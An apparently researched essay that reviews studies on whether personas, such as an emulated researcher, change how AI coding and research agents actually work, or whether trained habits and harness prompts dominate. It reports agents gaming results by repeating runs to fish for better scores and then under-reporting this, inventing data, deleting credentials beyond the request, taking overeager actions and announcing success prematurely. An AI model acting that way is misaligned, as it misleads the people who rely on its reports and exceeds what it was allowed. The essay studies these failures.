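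The forum debate is largely about whether reinforcement learning creates new agency or extends that of the simulated characters. In the comments on the post, one participant expected agent training to distort the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining data. A co-author compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share the same underlying bones but have become very different, and said that persona-like and other kinds of agency are hard to tell apart in current models. Elsewhere, sceptics point out that the exact wording of a prompt matters much less than it once did, which they take as a sign that models are moving away from their pretraining. Defenders reply that models learned to pursue goals by predicting people who pursue them, so later training will probably build on that.

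The two sides may make the same prediction about working habits, because a habit that grew out of human characters could still become strong enough to appear under every persona. Where the habit came from matters less here than whether it still depends on which character the model is playing.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model is from its default character while it plays another. They tested three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 275 roles, from reviewer and engineer to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response fully played the role, partly played it or ignored it.

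For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity separately over the responses that fully played it and those that partly played it. Each average is a long list of numbers, or vector, so a role could have two. They made a vector for the default Assistant in the same way. The axis is

Assistant Axis = (vector for the default Assistant) − (average vector of the fully played roles)

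A response's position on the Assistant Axis shows how Assistant-like the model's internal state was while writing it. The direction along which the roles varied most, found without using the axis's definition, was nearly the same in all three models and similar to the Assistant Axis. The default Assistant was close to one end of that direction.

They then added or subtracted some of this vector while the model was writing, a method called steering. They tested 50 roles near the Assistant's end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually took on the role but still identified themselves as an AI. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered model said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it said "I pray to the god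 of the code". Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on a new identity, though Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones.

Steering therefore changes how fully a model adopts a role, but the test measured adoption by asking questions such as "Who are you?". A model that says it is Alex Carter might still debug exactly as Qwen does. The researcher role is also close to the Assistant on this axis, so prompting a model to play a researcher may change its internal state very little. That would make it easier for the Assistant's habits to persist, unless the prompt describes a researcher much more unusual than the generic role. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also suggests that closeness matters, because training a model on stories about human characters shifted the Assistant towards the traits of those it resembled. If influence also runs the other way, training the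 Assistant would affect researcher personas more than pirate personas.

### Coding and the pull towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models drifted far from the Assistant's end of the axis in conversations about therapy and the nature of AI, but only slightly in coding and writing conversations, where they stayed within the Assistant's normal range. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Technical questions and requests for bounded tasks kept the model near the Assistant's end.

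This suggests that code work could pull a researcher persona back towards the Assistant. In an agent loop, the newest text is usually a test result or the contents of a file. If these have the same effect as technical questions from a user, every step pulls the agent slightly towards the Assistant, hundreds of times in a long run. The persona would then be weaker during the work than when someone asks about the researcher's background.

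But the evidence is indirect, because these conversations began with the default Assistant and no system prompt, so they don't test whether a model would return to the Assistant from another persona. In one case study, a model did return. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's past moved it further away, and requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations it was within the Assistant's range again, and it refused half the time when asked about obtaining a fake passport. This was a single conversation about trading, with a persona that safety training discourages. None of the three models had reasoning training, the conversations involved no tools, and a position on the axis doesn't measure how often an agent runs its tests.

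The evidence from real coding sessions is mixed. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped a recording of a long coding-agent session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. In a fresh chat a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after the session it might choose Python. Compared with the same models after meaningless filler text, 17 of 23 moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual Assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift appeared early and did not keep growing. In a follow-up with 57 sessions, the average shift depended heavily on which model did the judging, and the combined estimate from two judges was indistinguishable from zero.

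These results don't contradict the Assistant Axis study, because they concern wording and stated preferences rather than internal activity. When asked directly what they were, the models in the longer study still almost always identified themselves as AI assistants. Neither study gave a coding agent a persona and watched what it did. An agent with a librarian persona did decline to write code, which is what we would expect if a persona governed the work.

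How firmly a model keeps to the Assistant persona may also depend on its developer. Reflection trained its Beam model with reinforcement learning to keep its identity as an AI assistant, and the training tasks included attempts to change that identity. A model trained this way could also learn to resist a harmless persona, such as an emulated researcher. But the grading covered what Beam said about itself, so a model with this training might insist that it is Beam and still work through a bug as the researcher would.

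## The case that a difference in working style does little harm

An emulated researcher might talk like the original but keep its trained working habits. Some people would see little harm in this. If the agent fixes the crash, it hardly matters whether it read for nine steps or forty before its first edit.

The case is strongest where a machine can check the whole result. A proof checker, a program that goes through a formal proof line by line, accepts a valid proof whether it came from a patient mathematician or from an agent that hit many dead ends first. A test suite covers only the cases that someone thought to include, but its results don't depend on the author's working style either. Copying a real researcher too closely could even make the work worse, because researchers get tired, mistype variable names and forget what they read last week.

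Some researchers consider insensitivity to personas a merit. A user who asks for a sum wants the same answer whether the model is playing a poet or an accountant. Oh and colleagues therefore measured a model's worst score across many personas as well as its average, on both mathematics and code. Standard RLVR raised the average, and their own method improved the worst score more. They also wanted the model to adopt a persona convincingly when asked. These aims are compatible if a persona should change the model's manner but not its answers. But a model emulating a researcher also needs to answer some questions differently from the default model.

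Agents can also do much of the engineering in research without an assigned persona. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about personas in language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a complete paper. The experimenters had to fix one bug in the harness, but the agent resolved every other technical obstacle itself. A persona may matter less for engineering than for other research work, though, since personality prompts in one experiment left coding results mostly unchanged but lowered research results.

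### Right answers that ignore the evidence

An answer key checks less than a proof checker, because it covers only the final answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' correct answers about biological data came from the data. They ran the same agent on versions of each question's files with the relevant evidence intact, removed or reversed. On questions about single-cell data, Claude agents were right 95% of the time, but they were also right 83% of the time with no data. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also responded to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence, the agents scored 41%.

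The agents were probably recalling facts about the genes. On ten tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

One could reply that 95% accuracy is equally good however the agent reaches it, which is fair for questions whose answers biologists already have. But scientists mostly analyse new data to learn something nobody knows yet. The answer an agent remembers may then be wrong, and there is no answer key to check it against. How an agent works therefore affects how far anyone should rely on its next answer, even if every answer so far was correct.

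### Research decisions without an automatic check

Many research decisions have no answer key, such as which problem to choose, when to drop a line of work, how much evidence is enough and what to report. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote failed mainly on decisions like these. The original authors graded the two papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly motivated data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

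The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two papers are also a small sample. But a rerun of one project with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in much the same ways.

Neither this study nor the two discussed below gave an agent the persona of a named person, so they provide evidence about an agent's default decisions, which a persona would have to change.

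### Choosing a problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), someone else chooses the problem, and it comes with a way to check the answer. An agent with a habit of testing after every edit might favour research questions that have a ready-made score. An agent that is eager to finish might favour questions it can settle within its budget. A good researcher sometimes takes on a problem that has no ready-made score and can't be settled within the budget.

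Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared agents' choices with those of whole research communities. They gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, and measured how closely these matched the papers that people in those fields published in 2026. Another model compared the ideas on five points, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan. Because the human papers seldom match one another closely, the researchers used the level of agreement among those papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

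The agents were closer to the human papers on research problems than on plans for solving them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when assigned topics in machine learning systems, reached about 6% of the human level on problems but less than 1% on research plans. Llama 4 Scout was more even, at roughly a third of the human level on each. One human paper addressed the time large models lose fetching specialised components from slow memory, and its solution was to retrain the part of the model that selects components so that it would reuse recent ones. One agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding software to predict which components it would need, although another proposal from that agent's underlying model matched the human approach.

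A different choice isn't necessarily a bad one, so Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers judge 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale for expected success, the agents' proposals averaged 50 and the human papers 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

IdeaTaste does not directly test how well an agent emulates one person. A researcher with unusual taste picks problems that few others pick, so a perfect emulation of them could score badly. In the condition with the least guidance, the prompt told each agent only that it was a researcher in the area. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent's default choices are good enough when the emulation was built to reproduce a particular person's choices.

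### Dropping a line of work

A persistent agent could stay with an approach that the original would have abandoned. An agent eager to finish could instead give up a difficult idea for one it can complete, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did both.

The two agents began with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agent working on personas, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to building a detector and rejected them all within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget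 unspent.

The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that the project had failed. It is also unclear whether trained habits were the cause. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an early commitment that the agents couldn't undo. But they had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, though a second AI could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. If an explicit rule had so little effect, a persona describing a patient researcher might not do much better.

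Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar case from the research group Epoch AI. They asked agents to invent a better way of training language models and compared the results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It began to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments, although SDPO's inventors had already shown that it works. Someone using the agent to emulate a researcher known for staying with difficult ideas would want it to look for a fault in the implementation before giving up.

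### Judging the evidence

The habit of testing, changing something and testing again is useful in software, where a repair that passes reliable tests has usually succeeded. In a noisy experiment, the same habit can produce a false result. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average, so an agent that keeps the best run will appear to have found an improvement.

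Owen and Bye found this problem in practice when they gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen SDPO, 3,000 hours of processor time each. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to improve the score. Both wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". After Owen and Bye discounted the repeats, Fable 5 had no improvement left. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading and 15% after adjusting for its slower training.

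The agent decided how many runs to make and which one to submit. Each numerical score correctly measured one run but did not record those decisions, so the result alone may not be enough to judge the agent's work.

Gathering too little evidence can mislead an agent as easily as searching too much. Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no usable signal exists. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also reports that agents often ignore evidence they have gathered, commit to hypotheses without testing them and keep their beliefs when the data contradict them.

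### Deciding what to report

An agent that tends to present its results as finished may leave out whatever makes them look unfinished. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model with the best score in Owen and Bye's tests, based its method on a partial version of SDPO without saying so. Anyone using these results would have to check the work behind them, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent do it.

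But agents don't always overstate their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the finished papers misrepresented any experiments. The agents began with more attractive claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The difference may come from the task, since Owen and Bye asked for a method that beat a baseline, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper. The two studies also used different models.

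The honest papers had a different fault. David Africa, another of the original authors, found one so heavily hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done. That paper had 16 references and no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 52 references and 15 figures. Another run with a persona based on the original authors would show how much of that gap a persona closes.

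People who think results are enough could answer that expert review, perhaps by AI, can check such decisions afterwards. This has some support, since the AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, though they listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The AI reviews were also more lenient, mostly giving a weak reject where the experts rejected the papers outright. Because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

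### Trusting an emulation because of the original

If nobody can check a judgement directly, an emulation might still inherit some of the trust that people place in the original. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The original's judgement deserves trust because of how they make research decisions, such as when they drop an idea or what they accept as evidence.
2. The emulation makes those decisions as the original would.
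3. Therefore, the emulation's judgement deserves about as much trust as the original's.

The first premise reflects how science normally works. As Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, often because they lack the expertise, so collaboration requires trust, including trust in how colleagues trade off different risks. One such trade-off is how much evidence to demand, since a stricter standard admits fewer false effects but misses more real ones.

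Koskinen argues that people can trust only someone who can take responsibility for their actions, which also raises a difficulty for the conclusion. On this view, people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a rope, but the system can't answer for careless work. Koskinen was writing about tools such as image classifiers, but the point seems to apply to an emulation as well, because even a perfect one would have the original's judgement but not the original's accountability.

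The second premise fails when trained habits override the persona. If those habits determine when the agent stops looking for evidence, the original's good record is little help in judging whether the agent stopped too soon. The agent may still explain its decision in the original's voice.

A discussion of the forum post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* shows how much can depend on this premise. The post's author imagined an AI that faithfully simulates three months of work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was criticising the post in the comments. That simulation would create one capable of six months of work, and so on until a simulation could do many decades' worth. Each step would be small enough for one simulation to judge whether the next was trustworthy. The author offered this as an illustration and did not expect it to be an efficient method.

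Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. If each new simulation retained 95% of its predecessor's faithfulness, the last would retain about 70%. The author suggested that a varied group of simulations could notice and repair one another's faults. This would be less effective when trained habits override the persona, because simulations built on the same model would tend to share those habits. A simulation that accepts weak evidence is unlikely to object when its successor does the same.

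Yudkowsky raised the more basic objection that people can train a model to solve problems whose solutions they can verify, but if they can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones, training will exploit the flaws in their judgement. Another commenter asked why anyone should trust an AI trained on easily checked tasks to do well on tasks that nobody can check. The author replied that developers could train it to imitate how people improve their views, and examine whether it responds to new evidence as the most reasonable people would. That reply depends on how the agent works, because nobody can check its results.

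The second premise doesn't require a perfect copy. An emulation can type faster than the original, run more tests and read files in a different order without affecting the argument, and some of these differences might be improvements. But if the agent applies a different standard of evidence, even a better one, the original's record is no longer a reason to trust the agent's verdict. Someone would then have to show that the agent's own judgement is reliable, just as they would for an agent with no persona.

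## Do the habits come from the model or from the software around it?

An agent that keeps going when it should stop may have learned to do so in training, or it may be following an instruction in the prompt supplied by its harness, the software around the model. Anyone can delete that instruction, but a habit stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, remains when the model is moved to a different harness. If the prompt does contain such an instruction, an agent that seems to ignore its persona may only be following that instruction over the one that assigns the persona.

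Researchers can separate the model's influence from the harness's by running different models in the same harness, or the same model in different harnesses. They have made some comparisons of both kinds for three habits: persistence, frequent testing and eagerness to finish.

### Persistence

Persistence means carrying on after the evidence shows that an approach, or the whole task, won't work. The cleanest way to measure it is with tasks that no agent could complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses tasks that are impossible with the tools provided and counts how often agents carry on anyway. They did so frequently, and open-weight Qwen models were especially likely to continue. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, decades before the site existed. The agent sorted the videos by date and scrolled endlessly.

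Some agents look for a way around the obstacle instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) put faults and access restrictions in the way of software repairs, and some runs contained requests to guess credentials, open protected files or weaken tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) wrote tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description, and the pass rate measures cheating. A human researcher would probably ask someone about the contradiction.

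The length of failed runs is a weaker measure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses each, and the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the median successful one. That pattern can't come from a single harness prompt, but it may come from the tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 agents they studied took 14% to 112% more steps in failed runs. When different agents tried the same bug, though, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. Hard bugs make runs both longer and more likely to fail, so a long failed run doesn't show that the agent should have stopped sooner.

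Badertdinov and Golubev come closer to measuring fruitless persistence by counting the actions an agent attempts after its last productive one, meaning its last successful edit to the program or its last passing test. When they raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest setting to the highest, its runs grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4, but the number of actions after the last productive one fell by half an action. More than half of the extra actions were reading and exploring. An agent's apparent patience can therefore depend on reasoning effort, which is part of neither the persona nor the harness prompt.

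### Frequent testing

Testing habits vary widely between models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, compared six models on 500 bugs in a minimal harness. Its prompt recommended testing edge cases and left the rest to the model. MiniMax M2 wrote at least one new test file on 98.6% of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 on 83.6%, and GPT-5.2 on only 2.4%. GPT-5.2 still fixed 71.8% of the bugs, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 74.4%. Because all six models had the same harness and prompt, the differences most likely come from the models.

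The software company nilenso found a similar contrast in how often agents check their work. Its *Trajectory shapes* covers 730 runs each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, again with one harness and one prompt. Sonnet made about three checks per edit, and often reran passing tests without having changed the code. GPT-5 made about one check per three edits. These counts exclude scripts that reproduce the original bug, and GPT-5 ran those nearly three times as often as Sonnet. Including them would raise GPT-5 to about one check per two edits, still far below Sonnet.

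Agents sometimes use test files to inspect values rather than to test code. In files written by Claude Opus 4.5, Chen and colleagues found about 20 statements per bug that printed a value for the agent to read, and about five that checked a condition automatically. The other models' files also contained more print statements than checks. An experimenter who measured a persona's effect by counting test files would therefore count a lot of inspection as testing.

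### Eagerness to finish

Eagerness to finish is harder to define, because users usually want the agent to finish the task. It becomes a fault when the agent makes an unnecessary change, acts outside the request or reports success without checking.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents edited the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. Explicitly telling them to edit raised the rate from 35% to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5% to 63.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling them to reproduce the bug before editing barely changed Sonnet's rate and raised GPT-5.4 mini's. Telling them they could either fix the bug or abstain reduced needless edits, but they then also left some real bugs unfixed.

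*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines actions outside the request in a way that a program can apply. It calls an action overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location such as a folder of passwords. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files and the only copy of some credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials.

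However, agents don't always do more than the task requires. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) traced the code in 7,660 successful repairs and judged about 11% of it unnecessary. On one widely used set of bugs, 11 of 18 models left less unnecessary code than the human developers did.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. In 10.20% it had gone beyond the request, and in 11.11% it had acted before gathering enough information. These are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions, and one episode can fall into several categories.

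Tang and colleagues also have a category close to an override, for agents that follow their default practice instead of an explicit preference. One example is an agent that was asked for minimal code but added checks for data the developer had already validated. This category covers only 2.44% of episodes. But another 36.49% went into a residual category for clear instructions that the agent failed to follow, and learned habits could explain some of those failures. The records can't be used to compare models, because one of the two datasets doesn't name the model and Claude models dominate the other.

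Anthropic identified a more serious problem after a set of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. It found a recurring recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It had described milder forms of it in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

### Nineteen agents on the same 500 bugs

Mehtiyev and Assunção provide the best-known evidence that agents keep one way of working from task to task. They collected 9,374 trajectories from public leaderboard submissions by 19 agents, which combined 14 models with 8 harnesses. Apart from a few missing runs, every agent tried to fix the same 500 bugs.

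Fixed text-matching rules turned each step into one of 13 symbols so that logs in different formats could be compared. Each symbol records both an action and its result, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error have different symbols. Passing tests, failing tests and scripts that reproduce the bug also have their own symbols. Each run becomes a string of symbols, which shows when the first edit came and what share of the steps involved checking.

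For six of the agents, the measures for the first edit and for checking barely changed with the size of the correct repair, counted in lines changed. The stronger agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checking for small and large repairs alike, and the weaker ones spent 12% to 19%.

This looks like a fixed habit, but an agent can't know how long a repair will be before making it, and no agent managed some of the shortest ones. The agents did respond to difficulty by taking more steps on bugs that fewer agents could fix. The timing result may also be flawed, because Mehtiyev and Assunção describe examining the first ten steps of each run, and the strong agents' averages of 9.4 and 9.5 are very close to that limit. If they recorded every later first edit as step ten, that alone would make the lines flat, and the agents' real default would be later than step 9.

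They then compared Claude 4 Sonnet in two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' are 5,602 characters and include advice on efficiency, code quality and debugging. The model performed 18.2 checking actions per run in SWE-agent and 20.0 in OpenHands. It wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands, so the harness affected its choice of tools more than its amount of checking.

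Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that a strong model follows its own strategy. But the prompts in both harnesses list much the same steps: explore the code, test for the problem, make the repair and verify it. The model may have checked about as often in each harness because it was instructed to.

They also report that prompts have less influence on stronger models, based on success rates. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised the rate by about 20 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about 4 for Claude 4 Sonnet. However, a prompt could still affect how an agent works even if it no longer affects whether the agent succeeds. The two harnesses also have different tools, and nobody varied the prompt alone. The data are observational, with one run per agent on each bug.

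### People and agents on the same tasks

Coding agents might only seem to have fixed habits because they are always given coding tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified people for each task, let them use any software they liked, and recorded their screens, mouse and keyboard activity. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with either a GPT or a Claude model. This gave 48 human and 64 agent trajectories. A language model grouped the raw actions into steps with a stated goal, such as cleaning the data, and matched the human steps to the agent steps. The researchers then corrected the matches by hand.

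People and agents shared 83.0% of their broad steps, almost always in the same order, but they carried them out quite differently. Agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even when making slides or a logo, while people used a mixture of tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. When the work was broken into finer steps, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used code, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

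An emulation could therefore follow a researcher's plan and still carry out each part in its own way. That may be harmless if the script does the same job. It matters more if the researcher finds problems by looking through the data, because a script detects only the problems its author thought to check for.

The preference for programs appeared in products from three developers, so no single harness prompt can explain it. Two of the products were built for general computer use, but all of them offered programming tools. Other behaviour varied by product. For example, Manus checked with its user more often than the other agents did.

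Wang and colleagues also saw agents invent data. When one agent had trouble reading scanned bills, it made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. They suggest that training that rewards only the final output may reinforce this behavior, but they did not test this. When they gave the agent a description of how a person had done the task, it read the bills one at a time and completed the spreadsheet correctly. The invented figures therefore reflected the agent's default conduct more than a lack of ability.

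### Prompts that order the habits

Some harnesses include prompts that tell the agent to persist. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* quotes the prompt that OpenAI's Codex gives to GPT-5.2: "You must keep going until the query or task is completely resolved". The same prompt discourages the model from describing a solution without implementing it. Cursor's prompt is similar. Claude Code's prompt encourages the model to ask the user questions and warns it against adding features nobody requested. Gemini CLI has separate instructions for working with a user and working alone, and only the second set tells the model not to ask for more information.

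The harness is therefore a serious alternative explanation for persistence. But an instruction can also be a sign that the model lacks the habit. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, by nilenso and Breunig, describes developers as "fighting the weights". Several harnesses include instructions to write fewer comments and run tools in parallel, apparently because models otherwise write many comments and run tools one at a time. By the same reasoning, developers may tell a model to keep going because it tends to stop too early.

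The Codex prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 made for long coding tasks, lacks the instruction to persist. nilenso infers that OpenAI had trained the habit into the model and no longer needed to ask for it. That is plausible, though OpenAI could have shortened the prompt for other reasons.

*Trajectory shapes* reports a clearer sign of a learned habit. GPT-5 kept calling apply_patch, an editing tool that Codex provides but the harness in these runs did not. About 20% of its steps failed, many of them for this reason.

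### Changing the prompt and keeping the model

If prompts caused the habits, changing the prompt should change them. nilenso and Breunig ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, first with its own prompt and then with Codex's. With the Claude Code prompt, the agent tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. With the Codex prompt, it studied the code and documentation first, then implemented the solution once. It solved the selected problems with both prompts. The comparison was informal, but an emulated researcher might need to make this kind of change in how it works.

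In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file for each bug and two others to write none. The table compares these runs with earlier runs of the same models on the same 500 bugs.

| Model | Instruction | Bugs with a new test file, before | After | Bugs fixed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% | 95.6% | 359 | 359 |
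| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% | 97.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% | 30.2% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% | 14.6% | 300 | 291 |

One added instruction reversed GPT-5.2's habit almost completely, so the habit was evidently a default that the model followed when the prompt didn't say what to do. Kimi was harder to change, and still wrote test files for nearly a third of the bugs after being told not to. Adding a habit may be easier than removing one, but we can't tell from these results because the two instructions were given to different models. None of the changes in the number of bugs fixed was statistically significant.

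The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a persona to govern an agent's work, but the instructions were direct orders about one visible action. A persona usually leaves the model to infer what the person would do.

Changes in timing are harder to interpret. nilenso compared its benchmark runs with sessions in which a developer first asked for an analysis and told the agent not to implement anything yet. Claude's first edit came later as a share of the run, at 47% in these sessions against 35% in the benchmark, but earlier in steps. The sessions averaged 30.9 steps against 77.5, and multiplying the averages puts the first edit at roughly step 15 against step 27. The later share therefore isn't clear evidence of greater patience. The sessions also involved newer Claude models, a different harness and a person giving directions, any of which could explain either change.

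### Changing the harness and keeping the model

A harness also affects how a model behaves through its tools and permissions. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a built-in editing tool in a generic harness and 92.4% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 changed less. It made 69.0% of its edits by writing short Python scripts in the generic harness and 54.6% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

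The largest harness effect is on overeager actions. Qu and colleagues ran the same models in four products on 500 ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an overeager action in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%, across the three models tested in all four products), so its lower rate was not a result of doing less. Both products prompt the model to make only the changes that are needed, which makes prompt wording unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model also mattered, since the rate within Claude Code was 11.8% for MiniMax M2.7, less than half of Sonnet's.

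Failures can also depend on the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. Success rates differed little, but the amount of text processed per solved task varied by a factor of 40.

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on runs from four harnesses. The training barely changed how often the model searched, edited and tested within a given harness, while switching harnesses changed these frequencies much more. But the training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, so it may have been too weak to create new habits, and the result is poor evidence about models trained far more heavily.

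Some habits carry over from one harness to another. *DCAS* (2026) trained a model to imitate successful runs that included planning and were all recorded in one harness, and the model also planned in harnesses it had not been trained on. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) introduces a method that identifies the model inside an agent by how it checks its work, recovers from failures and handles tests that contradict the instructions. This method can work only if the model affects the agent's behaviour in recognisable ways.

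Badertdinov and Golubev's pairs of equally successful agents point the same way, because the two agents in each pair worked differently although they shared a harness and differed only in the model. (Their success in recognising individual agents from their habits is less informative here, because each of those agents was a combination of model and harness.)

The three habits therefore seem to have different mixtures of causes. How often an agent tests depends heavily on the model when the prompt doesn't mention testing, but a direct instruction can largely reverse the model's habit. Whether an agent oversteps its instructions depends at least as much on the harness as on the model. The cause of persistence is the least certain, because nobody seems to have run the same impossible tasks with and without an instruction to keep going.

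The choice of harness could easily distort a test of personas. Suppose an experimenter assigns an agent the persona of a researcher who abandons weak ideas early, but the harness's prompt includes an instruction to continue until the task is resolved. If the agent continues, it has followed that instruction, and the experimenter can't tell whether training overrode the persona. The experimenter would need to remove the instruction, run the agent again with and without the persona, and preferably repeat both runs in a second harness.

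## Does a persona change what an agent does, or only how it writes?

Nobody seems to have run that full comparison with a persona that describes how someone works. But several research teams have given models other kinds of persona and recorded both what the models did or produced and how they wrote. The personas included a librarian's life story, a list of unpleasant adjectives and a paragraph of opinion about immigration, and they had very different effects.

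### A librarian asked to write code

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) compares three biographical personas with a neutral prompt. Maya is a senior engineer who likes structure and explicit interfaces, Ron is a minimalist engineer from small start-ups, and Linnea is a research librarian. Each persona description runs to several paragraphs and contains no instructions on how to write code. Two models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) answered 12 programming tasks five times under each of the four conditions, producing 480 answers. Each answer was a single response written without tools, so there were no trajectories to compare.

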